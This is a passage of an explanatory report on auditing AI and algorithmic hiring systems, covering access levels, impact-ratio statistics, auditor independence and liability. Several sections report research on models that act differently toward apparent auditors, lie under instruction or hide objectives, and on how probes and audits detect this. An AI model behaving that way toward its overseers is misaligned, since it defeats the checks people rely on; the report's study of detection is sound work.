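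Even if Article 40 works well, it will leave out many outsiders. Journalists and campaigners can't normally use its route to internal data, and nobody can use either of its routes to examine a hiring tool or a welfare system. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues more generally that EU law does too little to support audits by researchers and civil society.

### What auditors say they need

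Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the biggest weakness of AI auditing. They do not accept trade secrets as a reason to refuse access, because every scheme they surveyed in other fields gives auditors some confidential information. Auditors can also test a model without receiving a copy, as NIST does when it tests face recognition software through an interface that hides the model. Raji and colleagues suggest that an oversight board could vet auditors and arrange such access. They want access open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics, because academics' interest in novel findings may not match what affected people need to know.

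They also recommend a national system for reporting harm, which would help auditors decide where to look. Robodebt produced plenty of complaints, but the people the payroll tool rejects can't complain about it because they don't know it exists. Complaints also give a skewed picture. Raji and colleagues cite research in which residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets. A reporting system would work better if deployers had to tell people when an algorithm was judging them.

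*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people in or around algorithm auditing, of whom 56 had worked on an audit, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Of 13 possible regulations, respondents gave top priority to compulsory audits, followed by telling people when automated decisions are made about them, and then systematic reporting of harm. They put formal accreditation of auditors near the bottom, although *Outsider Oversight* recommends it.

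None of the first-party auditors surveyed said they lacked access to the data or technical details they needed, but 58 per cent of second-party and 50 per cent of third-party auditors did. These groups were very small, with only 11 third-party auditors in the whole survey, and most respondents were American. Practitioners later interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) reported similar trouble getting good data that the auditee had not tampered with.

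Auditors rarely published their work. Of 43 auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked for documents, seven shared anything about their methods and four shared results. Most respondents favoured disclosure in principle, but several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented it. Interviewees also confirmed that fear of liability deters companies from audits.

The auditors complained most often about what happened after an audit. Eighty per cent had recommended changes that the auditee did not make, and 65 per cent said they needed, but did not get, a commitment to fix problems by a set date. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, told the researchers that companies would agree to audits only under pressure from regulators, lawsuits or damage to their reputation. She said that only the reputational risk existed at the time, and only sometimes.

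## How does an auditor reach a finding, and how much access does that take?

An auditor decides what to examine and which standard to apply, gets access, runs tests, draws a finding, reports it, and later checks what the company did about it. A company that would rather ignore the audit will look for a weak step. A limit at one step also limits the next. For example, if an auditor may only send invented applications to a hospital's hiring tool, she can't learn whether recruiters ever read the real applications it rejects, however well she tests it.

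### Model, system, organisation

The auditor could examine the vendor's model, the hospital's system or either organisation, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. To audit the model, she would change one detail of an application at a time and find that a two-year career gap lowers the score by 13 points. To audit the system in use, she would also look at the cut-off of 70, the automatic email and the actual applicants, and count those rejected. To audit the vendor as an organisation, she would examine who noticed the gap penalty in testing, whether they could have delayed the launch, and what happens to complaints.

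*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which concerns developers of the most capable models, uses the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from a part. For example, an auditor may test a developer's flagship model and miss a riskier version that only its staff use. The developer may add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit, which changes how the same model behaves. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once other software lets it carry out a series of actions. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model itself easy to steal.

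Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole. This makes sense if the worry is that a company might be running systems outsiders can't see. The payroll applicant's complaint is narrower, and auditing the system that rejected her would probably settle it sooner.

### The impact ratio, worked through

An auditor needs a standard for judging whether a measured result is acceptable. For American hiring, the usual standard is the four-fifths guideline, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to National Law Review.

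Suppose a warehouse firm rents the same tool as the hospital. The tool selects 80 of the 400 men who apply and 42 of the 300 women. To calculate the impact ratio, the auditor needs access only to each applicant's sex and result. The selection rates are 20 per cent for men and 14 per cent for women, so the ratio is 14/20 = 0.70, which is below the guideline of 0.80. Selecting six more women would have brought the ratio up to the guideline.

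The ratio alone does not show whether the gap might be a fluke. To judge that, the auditor can use a two-proportion test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, and p is the overall rate, 122 out of 700 or 0.174. The denominator is 0.029, so z is 0.06/0.029, or about 2.1. If the tool gave men and women the same chance, a gap at least this big would turn up about 4 per cent of the time. By convention, statisticians call a result significant if that figure is below 5 per cent.

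With half as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce such a gap about 14 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a real disparity is much weaker. In a very large firm, the ratio can pass even when the disparity is almost certainly real. If the tool selected 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, but z would be about 5.5. An auditor should therefore report the ratio, the test result and the counts behind them.

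Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. In the table, a shop chain that uses the same tool selects women more often than men.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse firm | 80 of 400 (20%) | 42 of 300 (14%) | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Warehouse firm, half the applicants | 40 of 200 (20%) | 21 of 150 (14%) | 0.70 | 1.5 |
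| Shop chain | 60 of 300 (20%) | 96 of 400 (24%) | 1.20 | −1.3 |
| Both firms, all applicants | 140 of 700 (20%) | 138 of 700 (19.7%) | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The vendor could truthfully publish the pooled figure of 0.99 even though women who applied to the warehouse were at a disadvantage. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither firm, if both treat men and women equally but more women apply to the choosier one.

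The choice of comparisons also affects the finding. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results.

An auditor can establish a disparity without knowing its cause. The tool may be marking down career gaps, or the men who applied may have had more warehouse experience. The finding gives the employer something to explain, and the employer may have a good explanation.

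The standard may soon lose some of its official backing. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the federal law on job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reported in July that other agencies could keep using them. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would remain without them. An auditor could still use 0.80 as a threshold but might have to defend it as her own choice.

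### Looking inside the model

The audit of the warehouse firm didn't require looking inside the tool, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that many other audits do. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and study its outputs. White-box access lets her examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input), and train it further. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible output. Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers the model's training data, source code and documentation, the developer's own test results, and details of how people use the model.

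Their main argument is that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. She can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. White-box access lets her calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. She can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

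Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be telling users what they want to hear about politics. A black-box auditor would compare the answers it gives conservatives and liberals, and might miss the conversations in which it panders. A white-box auditor could check whether the activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the chatbot can hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. Methods for reading activations are still imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so an auditor could miss a trace that is there.

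Cathy O'Neil, the auditor who doubted that companies would agree to audits without pressure, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She works from records of how a system treated real people, so she doesn't have to guess at inputs. She thinks auditors should establish whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find out why. An auditor also paid to fix problems would have an incentive to find fixable ones.

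The warehouse example supports O'Neil, since the auditor found a disparity without knowing anything about the model. But the auditor's method needs a history of decisions, so it can't help before a launch or with a failure too rare to have happened yet. The auditor's records come from the company, sometimes because a regulator requires them, so they arguably count as outside-the-box access by Casper and colleagues' definitions.

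In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider black-box access the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works for any kind of model. But a dishonest company could give auditors different answers from the ones its customers get, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

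The model might also treat auditors differently without anyone at the company intending it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt of the non-profit lab Transluce describes tests in which models adapted their behaviour to the person they seemed to be talking to, and tended to answer more cautiously when that person worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are getting harder to spot because newer models' visible reasoning no longer mentions that they have recognised the user.

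### How much access is enough?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied this dispute through experiments. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each probe was given (access), how many of the model's responses it was given (data), and how large the probe was (compute). Because they knew the right answers, they could score every combination and see when one resource could make up for a lack of another.

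In their fairness experiment, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, much like the gap between 20 and 14 per cent at the warehouse firm. The researchers trained 1,650 simple models for the experiment. Provided the probe was reasonably large, giving it up to 100 responses instead of 4 reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Letting it see inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the difficulty is collecting enough of them.

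Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. The researchers trained another 1,500 simple models and imagined a developer who sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They chose substitutes that reversed the prediction but still looked plausible. They measured success by the probability that the probe would score a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest response, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

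Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many responses they used. Their average result rose by 0.08 when they were given the numerical score behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the layer of the network nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. An auditor of a hiring tool could also catch such a developer by comparing its answers with the emails that real applicants received.

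The researchers also tested whether probes could tell when a language model was lying. Four models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Without access to the inner layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 replies. With access to one inner layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to more layers improved the scores very little.

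These lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. Even with full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind, a model avoids an answer it would normally give because the question seems to involve harm. Two of the models' probes did no better than chance on these lies, and deeper access to the model tended to make the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor with complete access could therefore be confident but wrong about a kind of deception she had not anticipated.

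The experiments give good reason to match an auditor's access to the question she is asking. To check selection rates, she should probably ask for more records before asking for the model's weights. If she suspects that the company is faking its answers, she needs inside access or another source to compare them with. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team without that access failed.

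The figures are too imprecise to write into law, though. The models in the fairness and cheating experiments had only five inputs each, and the charts of trade-offs show the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well the probes usually perform. Real auditors rarely have thousands of responses already labelled as honest or dishonest. A better method might also achieve more with the same access.

### Reasons to refuse, and ways around them

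Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and records of how people use a system may contain private conversations or, for a hiring tool, job applicants' personal details. Even ordinary customer access carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders extracted training data from models, or worked out some of the models' characteristics, just by sending queries.

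A company with something to hide can also use these reasons. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments give Google's claim some support for selection rates, but not for cases where the company might fake the outputs.

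Several arrangements would let an auditor study a model without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues suggest that she could send her tests to the company's servers, which would run them on the model's internals and return only the results. She could develop the tests on a mock version first. Someone could use certain combinations of results to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a process in which the company can object to a request and somebody else settles the dispute.

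The auditor could also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under contracts that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be a bigger leak risk than its auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire the staff.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model to pass. One answer is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that can hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

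If the records contain personal data, the auditor could send her calculation to the employer and get back only the totals for each group. The warehouse test used only such totals. But she would have to trust the employer's totals, so she might still want to check a sample of individual records under a confidentiality agreement.

Files are not much use to an auditor who cannot make sense of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

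### What the auditor takes on trust

The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report comes out, but not to rewrite the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state what the auditor examined, what she left out and why, what she concluded, and how much assurance readers can take from it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe the degree of assurance. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

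| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly testing it from outside | Most of what the company says about itself | Feasible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months, with a partial view of model internals, internal documents and interviews across the company | That the parts she sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving her | Expected by mid-2026, given investment | $1 million or more |
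| 3: high | Years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult, perhaps possible in early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Not feasible, perhaps possible in late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

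At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This could be true even if the company had a more dangerous version it never mentioned. At the second level, she repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model she examined is the one customers use. She could catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined fraud.

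An auditor at the third level would also track how the company's computers were used, because an undisclosed large training run would leave computing time unaccounted for. The fourth level is for parties that do not trust each other, as in an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

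This scheme is useful mainly because it makes auditors state their assumptions. The costs and dates are guesses, as Brundage and colleagues more or less admit, and several of them work for organisations that would gain from a bigger market for audits. A higher level doesn't make every finding more reliable. For the warehouse firm's impact ratio, complete applicant records would be far more useful than the model's weights.

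### When findings expire

After an audit, someone has to check whether the company fixed the problem, ideally by repeating the test on new applicants. But a finding can also become outdated without the company doing anything, if its supplier changes the model. Of the four language models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only one could still be tested under the same name a year later.

Facchini combined the founders' names and universities into 216 profiles and submitted each one 25 times with the same start-up pitch, so each model decided 5,400 times whether to invest and how much. Facchini repeated this in September 2026 and again five weeks later, adding newer models and, in the last round, five more pitches. The three rounds produced 248,400 decisions from five providers' models.

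The surviving model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its preference for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and its preference for founders with French names over white American ones disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. Five weeks later the elite preference was almost the same, at 0.38, which makes it less likely that the earlier change was noise.

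That comparison is less reassuring for other models. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, went from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, and Facchini could not tell whether this was a real change, because the study repeated each model only once. The 2025 records also don't show which version of GPT-4.1 answered. The study therefore gives good evidence that an old result may no longer be accurate, but it cannot establish how quickly results usually go out of date.

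All 16 rounds of testing on the original pitch showed a preference for elite graduates, but it sometimes took a different form in newer models. The older model from the Chinese company DeepSeek funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at the size of the investments would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

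Companies that rent these models may get little warning of a change. Facchini read the providers' policies and contracts and found that they promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and the French company Mistral each gave three months' notice before retiring a model, although their policies normally promise six. In October Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to a newer one. It announced the change in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses indicated it. New York City's law on hiring tools, by comparison, lets employers rely on an audit for up to a year.

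Facchini wants providers to state in every response which version of a model produced it, and wants a change of model to trigger a new audit. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of audits to what the auditor is checking. They suggest a yearly or half-yearly review of how a company makes decisions, an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of behaviour that can change overnight. The warehouse firm could do a basic version of this monitoring with the access it already pays for, by running the same 500 old applications through the tool every week and calling the auditor back if the scores changed.

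## What makes an auditor independent?

When the hiring tool's scores change and the warehouse firm needs another audit, the firm chooses the auditor. It pays her and can replace her next year. Her last report gave an impact ratio of 0.70, and the firm had hoped for at least 0.80. She knows that a more accommodating auditor could have pooled the warehouse's figures with the shop chain's and reported 0.99. Other firms will soon hear which auditor is easier to work with. The risk of losing work can affect what she writes even if nobody bribes her.

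An auditor is independent to the degree that her findings are free of the auditee's control and interests. People mostly argue about the independence of AI auditors by analogy with other industries. Some of those industries have produced good evidence, including a large randomised experiment.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, made heavily polluting plants submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private auditor, who must visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and send the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in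 their sample, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

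Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Most of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that figure by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the scheme.

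About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalty, cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The reduction is less certain than the result on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. If the researchers cap the most extreme readings, it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

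The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped. The researchers also argue, plausibly, that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the plant visit, or accept secret payments from the plant. Plants would also keep choosing auditors known for leniency if auditors weren't assigned at random.

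Back-checks work in Gujarat because a second team can measure the true value at the same outlet. The warehouse firm's impact ratio can be checked in a similar way, since anyone with the same records should also get 0.70. But no instrument can measure whether a developer's managers take safety warnings seriously. A regulator could pay auditors for agreeing with each other on such questions, but then they would earn the most by guessing the conventional answer. Even when a model's behaviour can be measured, the provider may change the model before the second team arrives.

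A regulator could partly solve this problem by planting faults. It could have someone train a model with a hidden flaw, or slip a few false claims into a set of company documents, and see which auditors notice. This resembles the earlier suggestion that the hospital add wrong rejections to its recruiter's queue. Such tests would expose lazy auditors, but only on faults that somebody had thought to plant.

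### Bias that auditors do not notice

A Gujarati auditor who reported readings he had never taken presumably knew he was cheating, but Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied auditors who were trying to be fair. They gave 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm five cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but the client was imaginary and no fee depended on the answer. The participants had also recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed in an auditing scandal, so they had reason to be strict.

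In another experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation. Advisers on a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those who shared in their client's gains, but with only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

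Paying for accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat but left a large bias in the advisers' valuations. The Gujarati auditors probably did better because they knew how to be accurate, since they only had to take a reading and write it down. An adviser who sincerely wants to value a company accurately doesn't know how much her loyalties have biased her estimate. AI audits involve both measurement and judgment. A flat fee from a central pool might be enough to get an auditor to report an impact ratio honestly, but an auditor who judges whether a company's safeguards are "adequate" also needs to stop thinking of the company as her client.

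*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their realising it. The paper followed a series of financial scandals, the most famous at Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, and an auditor who upset Enron's managers risked losing both. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The conviction put the firm out of business, although the Supreme Court overturned it in 2005.

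Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers must pay a fee to fund the board, but they don't choose its inspectors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress declined.

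There is some evidence that the board's inspections improve audits. Some foreign governments refused to let it inspect audit firms on their territory, so the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors it could inspect with those it couldn't, among foreign companies listed in the United States. His 2016 study found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study could compare audits with the true state of the accounts, and some of the extra warnings may have come from auditors protecting themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for frontier AI, with the power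 to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Can victims sue the auditor?

If people injured by a product can sue its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be careful that the client can't take away. European courts have spent more than a decade considering whether injured people can sue, in a case about breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with an unauthorised silicone gel. EU law required PIP to get certification from a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has approved for such checks, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. The fraud came to light in March 2010 and PIP became insolvent, so its victims had to seek compensation elsewhere.

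Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, she argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might break the rules. Palmer and Campbell explain in *Defective medical devices* (2017) that the court saw the certifier's role as protecting patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue.

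French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, annulled the reversal and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris. In 2021 that court found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not prove that they had the implant model TÜV had certified.

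Accounts of the next major rulings, from May 2023, differ. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the Cour de cassation quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the case to a court in Lyon. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that the same rulings confirmed TÜV's failure in its duties of checking, caution and vigilance. Both could be accurate if the court confirmed that failure and reopened other questions. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more French rulings, from 2024, under which a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections that the circumstances called for.

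TÜV's defence is that PIP deceived it too, and the criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud. PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive false documents, and the rules required TÜV to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. But a certifier can be both a victim of fraud and careless. The law firm CMS warns in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that a manufacturer's fraud may not protect a certifier if a thorough inspection would have discovered it.

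This threat of liability should make auditors check more thoroughly, but its effect is slow and uncertain. Courts had to decide after the event how careful TÜV should have been, even though certifiers had no settled practice for surprise visits at the time. The European Commission issued a recommendation on such visits only after the scandal. AI auditors have even less settled practice to follow. The payroll applicant might also have a weaker claim than the patients if the vendor's audit was voluntary, because the French cases rest on a compulsory scheme meant to protect patients. Auditors who fear lawsuits may write very narrow reports. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors some legal protection if they followed established best practice, but AI auditing does not yet have one.

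### Grading independence

The evidence so far concerns who controls the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that audits of AI agents can lose their independence in two other ways. The auditor may use AI herself, perhaps the same model she is auditing, and she may rely on records that the auditee could have changed. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on control of the auditor, her use of AI, and the records she relies on, and the lowest grade becomes the grade of the whole audit.

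| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology does she share with the auditee? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system review it themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards and hosting | The agent itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team under the same managers | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider that keeps the logs |
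| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee hires and pays | A different model, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud service | A provider that invents records before they enter a sealed log |
| 3 | An outsider whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and separate access to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produced the records |

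Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor to examine an agent that rejects job applicants for the hospital. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scoring, she gets 3 for control. But if she uses the agent's own underlying model to review its decisions, she gets 0 for technology, and the whole audit gets 0. Reading the applications herself avoids this problem because she then shares no software with the agent, but the audit still gets only 1 if the vendor could have edited the logs. If a vendor refuses to disclose which model it uses, the auditor can get at most 1 for technology.

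They use the lowest grade because a dishonest company needs only one weak point. It can get an auditor with perfect records dismissed, or fool an incorruptible one with a false log. But a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence measure different things. In their own worst-case calculations, an in-house team with separate technology and secure records, graded 1, exposes 52 per cent of the faults the auditee missed. An audit with 2 on every point exposes only 46 per cent, and an outside firm that uses the auditee's family of models exposes 9 per cent.

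These percentages are calculated from assumptions, for example that an in-house team reports 60 per cent of what it finds, so they are weak evidence of how real audits perform. But they show why one overall grade can mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades, which would let readers judge the weakness.

Secure records can also be incomplete. A log that nobody could have altered might cover only Monday's applications. The paper describes a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 that it might have read only in part, mostly because the reading had stopped at a size limit. The paper therefore recommends that every important record state what it covers and what it leaves out.

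Official guidance is often much vaguer than this. In September 2026 the British government published a risk toolkit for public-sector AI that recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Testers could meet that description while working in the same organisation and using the same model.

### Shared blind spots

Using the same model matters because an auditor who makes the auditee's mistakes can't correct them. Suppose the vendor's own testers miss a given fault with probability pA and the auditor misses it with probability pB. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is pA·pB. If they tend to miss the same faults, the chance is higher:

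Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, in which ρ is the covariance of the misses, Pr(both miss) − pA·pB, divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(pA(1 − pA)) and √(pB(1 − pB)). If each side misses a fifth of all faults, both standard deviations are 0.4, and the probability that both miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

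| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss a fault | Of 200 faults the vendor missed, how many the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The auditor finds 80 per cent of all faults in every row. In the last row she adds nothing, because she finds only what the vendor already knew. A less skilled auditor can be more useful if she tends to miss different faults from the vendor. If she misses 40 per cent of faults, but independently of the vendor, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. That is lower than the first auditor's 0.12 when ρ is 0.5, even though the first auditor misses half as many faults. This gives companies a reason to invite criticism from people who think differently from their engineers, such as the applicants their tools reject.

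Hiring more auditors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If any two of n auditors have correlation ρ, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of this many unrelated auditors:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, two auditors count as 1.3 independent ones, ten count as 1.8, and adding more never brings the total above 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, even though they came from seven families of models. The formula implies a correlation of about 0.44 between those judges. They were rating text, however, and AI models might be more or less correlated when they audit.

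The formula describes how far averaging reduces error, but not how likely every auditor is to miss the same fault. That depends on whether some faults are too hard for any of them to find. If nine auditors each miss 10 per cent of faults, and the correlation between any two auditors' misses is 0.44, all nine might miss as many as 4.6 per cent of faults or, under another assumption that fits the same figures, 0.9 per cent. To find out which is closer, a researcher would have to give the same planted faults to at least three auditors and count how often all of them miss one.

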